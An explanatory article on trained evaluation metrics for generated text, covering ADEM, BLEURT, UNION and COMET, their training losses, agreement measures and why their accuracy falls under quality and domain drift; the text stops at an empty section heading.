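# Trained evaluation models for generated text: how they work and why they fall out of date

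## What a trained evaluator is and how it is tested

A trained evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores or compares texts written by another model, called the generator, such as a translation system, summariser or chatbot. Its developers train it on judgements of text quality, most often from people and sometimes from a stronger model. Researchers use trained evaluators to rank generators and to train them, by rewarding the texts that the evaluator scores highly. An evaluator learns from texts that existed when its developers collected the judgements. Generators change after that, often quickly, and the evaluator's scores may not be accurate for texts unlike the ones it learned from.

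### Why people train a model to judge text

Human judgement is still the standard against which researchers check other evaluation methods, but it is slow and expensive to collect. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) notes that a researcher who waited a few days for ratings after every small change to a model would hardly progress. Human evaluations are also reported inconsistently. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) cites a sample of papers in which only 57% reported how many people took part.

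For years, the cheap alternative to human evaluation was to count shared words. BLEU, introduced in 2002, compares a machine translation with a reference translation written by a person. For each sequence length, usually one to four words, it computes the share of the machine translation's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and lowers the score if the translation is too short. ROUGE scores summaries in a similar way.

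Counting shared words is unreliable when two texts have the same meaning but different wording. In an example from Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, the reference translation describes grapefruit as "my most loved fruit". One candidate copies the reference but changes "most loved" to "most expensive". Another uses "my favorite fruit" and rewords the rest, so it shares fewer words with the reference but is a much better translation. Conversation is harder still because many different replies are acceptable. If someone suggests a movie, "Nah, let's do something active" is a good answer, but it may share no words with the reference reply.

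In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) tried to fix this without training on ratings. Their metric uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each word or word piece into a vector that depends on its context. It pairs each piece of the reference with the most similar piece of the candidate and averages the similarities to get a recall. It does the same in the other direction to get a precision, then combines the two into one score. Matching by vectors is meant to avoid errors like BLEU's preference for "people like visiting places abroad" over "consumers prefer imported cars" when the reference is "people like foreign cars". Zhang and colleagues used human ratings to choose which layer of BERT to read the vectors from, but they did not adjust BERT itself. Their reason was that learned metrics need costly human judgements for each dataset and may generalise poorly to new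 domains. BERTScore measures closeness to a reference, so it cannot be used where nobody has written one.

### Three forms and their losses

The simplest trained evaluator predicts a rating. It takes the input $x$ (a source sentence, an article, a conversation), the generated text $y$ and often a reference, and returns a number $s_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the evaluator's weights. Training minimises the squared distance from the human rating $h$:

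$$L_{\text{rating}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i - s_\theta(x_i,y_i)\right)^2$$

Evaluators of this form usually go by the name of learned metrics; BLEURT, from 2020, is a well-known one.

The second form learns from choices. Raters see two responses to the same input and pick one, and the evaluator, here a reward model, still gives each response its own number $r_\theta(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out for this purpose, turns the two numbers into a probability. With $y_w$ for the winner, $y_l$ for the loser and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$:

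$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)$$

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

The gap between two rewards is therefore the log odds that a rater prefers one response to the other, as *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts it. A gap of 2 in favour of the response the rater preferred means a predicted probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13. The same gap in favour of the other response gives a loss of 2.13. The loss depends only on gaps, so adding 10 to every reward for a given input would leave it unchanged, and a single reward has no absolute meaning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built such a model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by putting a single linear output on top of a language model that could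 already summarise. They had to fix the zero point by hand, and set it so that the human-written references averaged 0.

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared a loss based on ratings with one based on preferences, using the same 2,500 rated summaries of news articles. They derived the preferences from the ratings, so neither version had better information. The preference loss generally gave the better ranking, which makes sense because it penalises wrong order and ignores whether the scores fit the rating scale.

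In the third form the evaluator is a language model that writes its verdict. A fine-tuned judge typically receives a question and two responses, and produces an explanation followed by the name of the winner. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes the usual ways to train one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers sample written judgements from a teacher model, keep those whose verdict matches the known label, and train the judge to reproduce them token by token. The loss for a judgement $o$ made up of tokens $o_1,\dots,o_T$ is $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})$, where $x$ now covers the question and both responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the judgements that reached the wrong verdict. Its loss has the same logistic shape as Bradley-Terry, with a correct judgement $o^+$ as winner and an incorrect one $o^-$ as loser:

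$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(o^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(o^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the judge before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to movement away from it.

Reinforcement learning trains the judge without a teacher. The judge writes its own reasoning and receives a reward of 1 if its final verdict $c$ matches the label $c^*$, and 0 otherwise. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) criticizes this method for giving every token the same credit, including those where the judge picks and weighs its criteria. A judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason still receives a reward of 1.

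These forms overlap in practice. Some fine-tuned judges evaluate one response at a time. For example, the small judge in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) writes a rationale and then a yes-or-no verdict on a single criterion. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses the confidence of a verdict-writing model as the reward for training a generator, and uses no written rationales in the training data.

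A prompted judge produces the same kind of output without being trained as an evaluator. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, show a typical prompt. It contains a definition of consistency as factual agreement between summary and source, the article and its summary, and an instruction to rate consistency from 1 to 5 with a rationale. A user can change the standard a prompted judge applies by rewriting the instructions, whereas part of a trained evaluator's standard is stored in its weights.

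### ADEM, an early case

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, built one of the first neural evaluators for open conversation, which they called ADEM. They collected 4,104 Twitter replies from four sources (two retrieval systems, one neural generator and human writers) and paid crowd workers to rate each for appropriateness from 1 to 5. A pretrained network encoded the conversation, the reference reply and the candidate reply as vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. The score was

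$$\text{score} = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\left(M^{\top}\mathbf{c} + N^{\top}\mathbf{r}\right) - a}{b}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ to bring it into the range of the ratings. A reply scored well if its vector pointed the same way as the transformed vectors of the conversation and the reference. Training on squared error adjusted only the matrices $M$ and $N$.

On 616 held-out replies, ADEM's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.44, against 0.12 for a version of BLEU. That was a large gain over word counting, but the correlation was still modest. Lowe and colleagues then retrained ADEM four times, each time leaving out the replies from one source and testing it on that source alone. The correlation fell to an average of 0.13, and for one of the retrieval systems it was 0.03. They concluded that ADEM generalises to every source except that one, which seems generous. But the test probably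 exaggerates the problem, because one source's replies vary less in quality than those of four sources together, and a narrower spread by itself lowers a correlation.

ADEM's developers also noticed that it gave middling scores, and attributed this to training with squared error. An evaluator that cannot tell good responses from bad ones minimizes its squared error by giving every response the average rating. More generally, when an evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.44 with the ratings, squared error is lowest if the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.44 times that of the ratings.

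Two years later Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, ran the model on Twitter conversations whose replies people had rated at 4 or higher on average. ADEM's mean score for those replies was 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Reversing the word order left the mean at 2.75. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the real reply in 86.93% of conversations. For each conversation, they then searched about 470,000 tweets for the reply ADEM scored highest. Human annotators rated a sample of 250 of the high-scoring replies at 1.9 on average.

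Sai and colleagues attributed the bunching to the formula, arguing that a score built from products of vectors squeezes the reply vectors into a narrow cone. This is hard to reconcile with how ADEM was built, because the network that produced the vectors never learned from the human scores. The squared-error explanation fits better. Under either explanation, ADEM achieved a respectable correlation on held-out data while being barely sensitive to word order. The held-out replies came from the same four sources as the training replies, and none of those sources was likely to produce a sentence with its words in reverse order.

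### How researchers measure agreement

Testing an evaluator means comparing its output with fresh human judgements. Segment-level tests do this text by text. System-level tests average each generator's scores first, then compare the evaluator's ranking of the generators with the human ranking. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so agreement figures are higher at system level. ADEM reached 0.95, although it was tested on only four "systems", one of which was people.

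Pearson's correlation $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau ignores the size of the scores and looks at order. In the version that Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use,

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

where $P$ counts the pairs that the evaluator and the people put in the same order, $Q$ the pairs they put in opposite orders, and $T$ and $U$ the pairs tied only for the evaluator or only for the people. Pairwise accuracy is simpler still: the share of pairs in the right order.

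Take four invented texts, with human and evaluator scores out of 100:

| Text | People | Evaluator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| B | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| C | 40 | 32 | −8 |
| D | 30 | 38 | +8 |

Four texts make six pairs. The evaluator orders five correctly but swaps C and D, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 and pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Without ties, tau always equals 2 × accuracy − 1. Pearson's $r$ is 0.94 because the swapped texts had similar scores.

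A few outliers can greatly inflate a Pearson correlation. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) looked at 22 English–German translation systems, two of them far worse than the rest. The metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers.

Some judges that compare two responses side by side favour whichever comes first, so they should also be tested for consistent accuracy, which counts a judgement as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 0% on consistent accuracy, while one that picks at random scores 50% and 25%. Evaluators that score each response separately cannot have this bias.

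No metric can realistically score 1 on any of these measures. Even one that predicted true human opinion exactly would fall short of a perfect correlation, because the ratings in any sample contain noise, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out. Stiennon and colleagues found that two of their own researchers agreed 73% of the time when comparing the same summaries. Scores also depend on who the raters are. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews work in which language-model judges agreed more with non-experts than with experts.

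### Why agreement falls when the texts are close

Suppose the generators improve and people now rate the four texts 80, 78, 76 and 74. The same evaluator makes the same errors as before, so it scores them 75, 83, 68 and 82. It now ranks three pairs correctly and three incorrectly. Tau has dropped from 0.67 to 0, and Pearson's $r$ from 0.94 to −0.11.

The general rule is short. If an evaluator's score equals true quality plus an independent error, then

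$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of quality among the texts and $\sigma_e$ the typical size of the error. With an error of 8 points the correlation is 0.93 when quality has a standard deviation of 20, and 0.35 when it has one of 3. Noise in the human ratings pushes both figures down further, and hurts the narrow set more.

Real metrics show the effect. Deutsch and colleagues found that BERTScore had a tau of 0.77 over all pairs of 16 summarisation systems, but only 0.42 on the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScores. For pairs whose ROUGE scores differed by no more than half a point, about the improvement that a typical new paper reported, ROUGE had a tau of 0.08 on one dataset and 0.0 on another. They warn that the exact values are uncertain because few pairs remain after such a cut.

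Mathur and colleagues tested whether evaluators are less reliable on good text in general. Earlier work had found that for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between metrics and human judgments fell when only the best systems were kept, sometimes to below zero. But keeping fewer systems also makes the correlation less stable, so they slid a window of constant size from the worst systems to the best. Agreement fluctuated but showed no consistent decline with quality. They suggest that low agreement may be caused by closeness between systems, but acknowledge that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to settle it. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) also found an exception to the decline in one of its datasets, where several metrics agreed better with people among the top systems.

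A lower correlation on the output of newer generators is weak evidence that an evaluator has become outdated. The evidence would be stronger if a second evaluator, trained on newer judgements, did well on the same texts, or if the correlation were still lower on new texts with the same spread of quality as the old ones. The cause matters little to someone choosing between two strong systems, because the evaluator cannot distinguish them either way.

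### What can change after training

The responses an evaluator judges may change after its training ends. Each set of generators produces its own range of texts, with a typical quality, style and errors, and this response distribution shifts as generators improve. We call this shift quality drift.

The inputs may also change, which is called domain shift. Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM on Twitter chat and left open whether it would work on other kinds of conversation. Both changes can happen at once, as when people ask a better chatbot harder questions. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* formally separates the two.

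An evaluator also needs criteria to judge by. ADEM's raters scored replies for appropriateness, and a bland reply is appropriate almost anywhere. Lowe and colleagues accepted that their model would also score generic replies highly. A developer who wanted engaging conversation would need a different criterion, even with the same users and chatbot.

Two suspected limits recur in discussions of why evaluators fail under these changes. One is scale, meaning both the number of parameters in the evaluator and the number of labelled judgements used to train it. ADEM learned two 50-by-50 matrices, about 5,000 parameters, from 2,872 ratings. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

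The other limit is that most evaluators are static, so their weights stay fixed after training while the generators improve. Fixed weights are useful because scores from different years are comparable only if the evaluator stays the same, but they do not guarantee steady agreement with people. BLEU has no trained weights and has hardly changed since 2002, yet Mathur and colleagues note that its correlation with human scores for translation between English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016. The correlation was low for most of the years up to 2012, possibly because strong rule-based translation systems, which BLEU tended to score too low, were still competing.

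## BLEURT and early tests on better or unfamiliar text

Zhang and colleagues kept human ratings out of BERTScore partly because they expected a metric trained on ratings to generalise poorly. A year later, in *BLEURT* (2020), Sellam, Das and Parikh of Google Research trained a metric on ratings and tried to remove that weakness. They were worried about new domains and about quality drift, where a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019.

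### From BERT to a rating

BLEURT joins a reference and a candidate, both in English, into one input for BERT. BERT returns a vector for each token and one more, $\mathbf{v}_0$, for a classification token that always stands at the start. Every vector depends on the whole input, so $\mathbf{v}_0$ can carry information about how the two sentences differ. A linear layer turns it into a predicted rating:

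$$\hat{y} = W\mathbf{v}_0 + b$$

Training on squared error changes $W$, $b$ and all of BERT's own weights, whereas training ADEM changed only two small matrices. BLEURT's base version has 12 layers and its large version has 24.

A network of this size can fit a few thousand examples closely without learning much that carries over to other texts. Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 rated translations to train on for the 2017 translation benchmark, and they could not collect output from generators that did not exist yet. So they added a training stage between BERT's original training and the human ratings, using artificial sentence pairs that differ in as many ways as possible.

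### Training on altered sentences

Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia text as references and made about 6.5 million altered versions of them. For some, they hid up to 15 tokens and used BERT to fill the gaps, which keeps a sentence fluent but may change its meaning. For others, they used back-translation, which means translating the sentence into another language and back into English with a translation model. The result usually keeps the meaning in different words, and any errors resemble those of a real translation system. They also dropped random words from about 30% of the altered sentences, because generators sometimes cut a text short or produce nothing.

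For example, gap-filling might change the invented segment "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932" to "The bridge opened to visitors in 1932". Back-translation might produce "Traffic began using the bridge in 1932", and word dropping might leave "The bridge to in".

Nobody rated these pairs. Sellam and colleagues computed nine training signals for each pair automatically:

| Signal | What it measures |
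|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared word sequences |
| ROUGE | Shared word sequences, as precision, recall and their combination |
| BERTScore | Similarity of BERT's vectors, in the same three forms |
| Back-translation likelihood (four signals) | How probable each sentence is as a back-translation of the other, through French and through German |
| Entailment | Whether the original implies the altered sentence, contradicts it or does neither |
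| Back-translation flag | Whether back-translation or gap-filling produced the altered sentence |

The back-translation likelihood is the least obvious of these. Let $z$ be the original sentence and $\tilde{z}$ the altered one. A translation model finds the most probable French version of $z$, written $z^*_{\text{fr}}$. A second model, from French to English, then gives the probability of getting $\tilde{z}$ from that French sentence. The signal is

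$$\tau = \frac{\log P(\tilde{z}\mid z^*_{\text{fr}})}{|\tilde{z}|}$$

where $|\tilde{z}|$ is the number of tokens, so that long sentences do not score lower merely for being long. A paraphrase can get a high value even if it shares few words with the original.

BLEURT learns to predict all nine signals from $\mathbf{v}_0$, with a separate linear layer for each. The loss adds up the errors over $M$ pairs:

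$$L_{\text{synthetic}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\gamma_k\,\ell_k\left(\tau_k^m,\hat{\tau}_k^m\right)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the error on signal $k$ (squared error for numerical signals, cross-entropy for categorical ones), and $\gamma_k$ is that signal's weight. This stage lasts 800,000 training steps, followed by 40,000 steps of fine-tuning on human ratings.

Most of this training therefore teaches BLEURT to imitate older metrics, including BLEU, whose faults were a reason for building it. When Sellam and colleagues tested the signals separately on the 2017 ratings, BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation likelihoods improved the finished metric, but BLEU and ROUGE made it worse. They kept both, arguing that the two might still help on tasks where their scores match human ratings.

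### The gain on translation ratings

The main test used data from WMT, an annual machine translation conference where researchers compare metrics with human ratings. The table gives the average segment-level Kendall's tau for translations into English, multiplied by 100.

| Metric | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | 32.4 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| BERTScore with BERT | 53.3 | 31.0 | 30.0 |
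| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 58.0 | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| BLEURT base, no synthetic pairs | 56.8 | 33.6 | 32.3 |
| BLEURT base | 61.0 | 34.9 | 33.6 |
| BLEURT large, no synthetic pairs | 59.8 | 34.5 | 33.2 |
| BLEURT large | 62.5 | 35.6 | 33.8 |

In 2017, the synthetic pairs added 4.2 points to the base model and 2.7 to the large one. In all three years, the base model with synthetic pairs beat the large model without them, so this extra training helped more than doubling the number of layers.

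The gains were smaller in 2018 and 2019. Sellam and colleagues attribute this to larger sets of human ratings, which leave less for synthetic data to add, but that can only be part of the explanation. The 2018 training set had 9,492 ratings, less than twice as many as the 2017 set, yet the base model's gain fell from 4.2 points to 1.3. The 2019 training set was more than fifteen times larger than the 2018 one, and the gain was still 1.3. The human ratings used for testing were also noisier in 2018 and 2019, which lowers every metric's tau and shrinks the gaps between metrics.

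For each year, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT only on ratings from earlier years, so the table is also a mild test of real drift. BLEURT stayed ahead, but its lead over BERTScore with RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) narrowed from 4.5 points to 1.8. On WMT's official measure for 2019, which ignores pairs of translations that people rated less than 25 points apart out of 100, the two metrics tied at 33.6. A better pretrained model let BERTScore reach that score without any training on ratings.

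### Training on poor translations and testing on good ones

To simulate a larger change than a year or two of progress in translation, Sellam and colleagues resampled the 2017 data so that BLEURT trained mostly on poor translations and then scored mostly good ones. They chose 2017 because that year's organisers had collected 15 ratings for each translation, which made the average ratings almost perfectly repeatable.

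They sorted the translations by rating into ten bins of equal size, with bin 1 the worst, and kept each translation in bin $B$ with probability

$$p_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{B^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{(11-B)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the skew factor. A skew factor of 0 kept every translation. At 1, a translation from the best bin had a one in ten chance of staying in the training set, and at 3 it had a one in a thousand chance. At that setting, about 84% of the training examples came from the worst tenth of translations, and about 84% of the test examples came from the best tenth.

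| Skew factor | Chance of keeping a top-bin translation for training | Share of training set left | Approximate number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5,344 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 50.7% | 2,710 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 30.3% | 1,620 |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 20.4% | 1,090 |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 11.9% | 640 |

Sellam and colleagues varied the skew of the training set and the test set independently. Skewing the test set lowered every metric's agreement with human ratings, even for metrics with no training, as expected when the translations are closer in quality. Skewing the training set could hurt only BLEURT. Without synthetic pairs, BLEURT dropped below BERTScore at a skew of 1.0 and below sentence BLEU from 1.5 on. With synthetic pairs, it stayed above both until the most extreme skew, 3.0, where it fell below them.

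A metric trained only on bad translations can learn which errors make a translation terrible, but it has no examples of the small differences between a good translation and an excellent one. The synthetic pairs may have helped because back-translation supplies millions of near-perfect paraphrases, which gave BLEURT examples from the top of the scale before it was trained on any ratings. At a skew of 3.0, fine-tuning may have overwritten some of what BLEURT learned from them. Sellam and colleagues chose the best saved version of the model using a validation set with the same skew as the training set, so they could not have detected this loss from the validation results.

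However, the table shows that the training set shrinks as the skew grows, so a drop in agreement could come from worse examples or from fewer of them. An easy control would have been to train on 640 randomly chosen translations and test on the same good translations, but Sellam and colleagues report no such comparison.

All the translations, including the excellent ones, also came from systems from 2017 or earlier. Newer generators may make errors that no older system made, or may write better than the people who wrote the references. Reiter (2026) argues in *NLG Evaluation* that comparing a text with a human reference makes no sense if we expect the text to be better than the reference. BLEURT could give such a text a lower score for departing from the reference, and reweighting old translations cannot show how often that would happen.

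### A new task and rare words

Sellam and colleagues also tested BLEURT outside translation, using data from the 2017 WebNLG challenge. In that challenge, nine systems turned small sets of facts about subjects such as buildings, cities and artists into English sentences. Human raters scored the sentences for semantics, grammar and fluency, which gave 4,677 sentence pairs for each criterion. Sellam and colleagues used between none and about half of these pairs for training. In some runs they held out whole systems, and in others whole sets of facts.

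Without synthetic pairs or translation ratings, the BERT-based metric needed about a third of the WebNLG data, roughly 1,560 pairs, to beat the baselines on most of the tasks, and it still lagged on semantics when tested on systems that weren't in its training data. After training on synthetic pairs, it was competitive using 836 WebNLG pairs. After training on synthetic pairs and translation ratings but no WebNLG ratings, it was about as good as BERTScore.

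These numbers give a hint about whether drift or a shortage of data caused the failures in the skew experiment. On WebNLG, BERT without synthetic pairs performed poorly with fewer than 1,560 examples, even though its training data still included the good ones. A shortage of data may therefore explain much of its failure at skews of 1.0 and 1.5, where it had about 1,620 and 1,090 examples. The full model's failure at 3.0 looks more like drift, since it had adapted to a new task with only slightly more examples than it had at 3.0. The comparison is rough because WebNLG is a different task.

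BLEURT had been trained on millions of synthetic pairs and thousands of translation ratings, but without any WebNLG ratings it only matched a metric that needed neither kind of data. It outperformed that metric once it had some WebNLG ratings to learn from. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning software, distributes BLEURT with a description saying that users can run it as it is but should expect better results if they fine-tune it for their own application.

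Unfamiliar words can distort BLEURT's scores even within translation. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) examines 40 translations for which BLEURT's score had risen sharply while BLEU's had fallen. The researchers judged 25 to be better than the baseline translation, 10 about the same and 5 worse, so BLEURT was usually right when the two metrics disagreed. But they also found translations of nearly identical quality with very different BLEURT scores, and traced some of these differences to rare words.

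### UNION, a story metric trained without ratings

References are less useful for stories than for translations. *UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) gives an example of a story that has to continue from "Jack was at the bar." A sensible continuation, where Jack drinks too much and loses over a hundred dollars, gets a BLEU score of 0.14 because the reference is about a lost phone. A muddled one, where Jack gets drunk twice and then starts drinking, gets 0.20.

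Guan and Huang doubted that BLEURT's method would work for stories, because its synthetic training relies on automatic metrics and none were reliable for judging stories. Their metric, UNION, uses no reference and no human ratings. They took stories written by people, damaged copies of them, and trained BERT to estimate the probability that a story was an undamaged original. UNION is only loosely a trained evaluator, since its labels record whether the researchers had damaged a story rather than how people rated it.

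They modelled the damage on faults that annotators had found in 381 bad machine-written stories. Conflicting logic was the most common, in 67.5% of them, and 44.1% had repeated plots. To imitate such faults, Guan and Huang repeated phrases or sentences, swapped in antonyms or sentences from other stories, shuffled the order of sentences, and added or removed words like "not". Half of the damaged stories received a single kind of damage and the rest received two or more. UNION also had to reconstruct the original story from the damaged one:

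$$L = L_{\text{classify}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{reconstruct}}$$

Guan and Huang tested UNION on ROCStories, a dataset of five-sentence everyday stories, and WritingPrompts, a dataset of much longer stories from an online forum, which they cut to about 200 words. For each dataset, they had several generators write new stories and seven annotators judge each one. UNION's Pearson correlation with the annotators' judgments was 0.37 on both datasets, while BLEURT's was 0.23 on ROCStories and 0.22 on WritingPrompts. The comparison was uneven because BLEURT was fine-tuned on only 360 rated stories for ROCStories and 180 for WritingPrompts, while UNION was trained on 88,344 and 272,600 human-written stories, plus an equal number of damaged copies.

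They also trained a BERT classifier to distinguish human-written stories from the output of the same generators that wrote the test stories. Its correlations were 0.04 and 0.06. Training on output from these generators did not help, probably because the classifier had learned to detect features of machine writing that all the test stories shared.

To test quality drift, Guan and Huang built eight test sets from the ROCStories output, ranging from mostly bad stories to mostly good ones. UNION had the highest correlation on all eight and varied less than the other metrics. This test was easier than the one Sellam and colleagues gave BLEURT, because only the test stories changed and UNION's training always included good stories written by people.

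### OpenMEVA's tests on other generators and datasets

The next year, *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a larger benchmark for story metrics. Its 2,000 stories, half based on ROCStories and half on WritingPrompts, came from five generators, ranging from a simple neural network to two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each story received five ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

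UNION again had the highest correlations, 0.41 on ROCStories and 0.33 on WritingPrompts. BLEURT, fine-tuned on the ratings from the UNION study, reached 0.32 and 0.17. BLEU's correlations were slightly below zero on both.

The way Guan and colleagues filtered the ratings may have favoured UNION. Annotators saw each group of generated stories together with a human-written story and a deliberately damaged one. Guan and colleagues threw out the ratings of anyone who gave the human story less than 4 or the damaged one more than 2. This removed 38.7% of the assignments for ROCStories and 75.4% for WritingPrompts. The filter sensibly catches careless workers, but also selects people who share the assumption behind UNION's training, that human stories are good and damaged ones are bad.

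To test what they called model drift, Guan and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each generator's 200 stories. The table compares UNION with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The model was GPT-2, fine-tuned on human stories from the same dataset, and lower perplexity counted as better.

| Generator | UNION, ROCStories | Perplexity, ROCStories | UNION, WritingPrompts | Perplexity, WritingPrompts |
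|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Plan&Write | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Fusion | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 with added knowledge | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| All five together | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Every figure for a single generator is lower than the figure for all five together. Part of UNION's overall score evidently came from distinguishing weak generators from strong ones, which is easier than ranking stories by the same generator. With 200 stories per generator, each individual figure has a standard error of about 0.07, so many of the differences between generators could be due to chance.

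Guan and colleagues conclude that the metrics generalise poorly across generators. UNION did rank one generator's stories badly, but the results are weak evidence of drift. UNION had not trained on output from any of the five generators, so there was no familiar one for comparison. In their ADEM experiment, Lowe and colleagues left out one source of replies at a time, which came closer to testing what happens when the generator changes.

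Their test of dataset drift is more informative. They trained two versions of each metric, one on each collection of stories, and tested both versions on output from both collections. The table groups the results by test set, so each row compares the two versions of a metric on the same stories.

| Metric | Test stories | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
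| UNION | ROCStories | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| UNION | WritingPrompts | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity | ROCStories | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Perplexity | WritingPrompts | 0.30 | 0.24 |

A narrower range of quality cannot explain these drops, because the stories and the human ratings are the same within each row. UNION lost about half its correlation on ROCStories and 30% on WritingPrompts. Guan and colleagues describe the losses of UNION and perplexity as similar, but perplexity lost much less. After the switch, its correlation was slightly higher than UNION's on both datasets.

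The original UNION study had also tested BLEURT with the same switch. BLEURT's correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.13 on ROCStories and from 0.22 to 0.16 on WritingPrompts. UNION's correlation remained higher, but it fell by a similar share on ROCStories (46%, against 43% for BLEURT) and a somewhat smaller share on WritingPrompts. UNION didn't use human ratings, but it still depended on its training data. It had learned to recognize damage in one kind of story, and damage to a five-sentence anecdote looks different from damage to a long piece of forum fiction.

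Guan and colleagues also altered human-written stories in specific ways to find out which faults each metric could detect. Repetition was one of the faults UNION had been trained on, and on ROCStories its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with whether a story was free of repeated phrases and sentences. The correlation was only 0.14 for stories with cause and effect reversed or confused, and 0.18 for stories with events in the wrong order. On WritingPrompts, both of these correlations were about 0.05. Training on stories with shuffled sentences apparently did little to help UNION detect errors in the logic or order of events.

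It was far more sensitive to spelling. On ROCStories, its scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the absence of typos, even though the typos affected fewer than 2% of the words. A generator that wrote incoherent stories with perfect spelling would have benefited from both weaknesses.

Researchers now use metrics like BLEURT mostly to supplement other measures. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), for example, reports BLEURT alongside BLEU and a prompted judge. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues surveyed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found prompted judges in 46% of those from 2025. They recommend supplementing or replacing word-overlap metrics with BLEURT, BERTScore or COMET. COMET is the most established of the three in machine translation, where it appeared in 39% of papers from 2025, although BLEU still appeared in 62%.

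## COMET and translation metrics in new domains

COMET, released by the translation company Unbabel in 2020, uses the source sentence as well as the reference and works in many languages, whereas BLEURT was at first English-only. COMET was trained on human ratings collected at the yearly WMT conference, and much of the rated text was news. In 2022, the organisers of WMT's metrics contest urged researchers to give up BLEU and described fine-tuned neural metrics as robust across domains. Their test data that year covered news, e-commerce, social media and conversation, but not medicine or other technical subjects.

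### From three sentences to one score

COMET uses a pretrained multilingual model, usually XLM-RoBERTa, to encode the source, the translation and the reference separately. It then condenses the token vectors of each sentence into a single vector, which gives $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{r}$. The standard version joins these into one long input:

$$\mathbf{x} = \left[\mathbf{t};\ \mathbf{r};\ \mathbf{t}\odot\mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{t}\odot\mathbf{r};\ |\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{s}|;\ |\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{r}|\right]$$

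The semicolons join vectors end to end, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The products and differences show how close the translation is to the source and to the reference. A small neural network turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a predicted rating, and training adjusts both this network and the multilingual encoder to reduce the squared error.

Some versions of COMET judge a translation against the source alone, without a reference. Translators call this quality estimation, and it is useful in commercial work, where nobody has written a reference. The best known of these versions is COMETKiwi, from 2022.

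### How people rate translations

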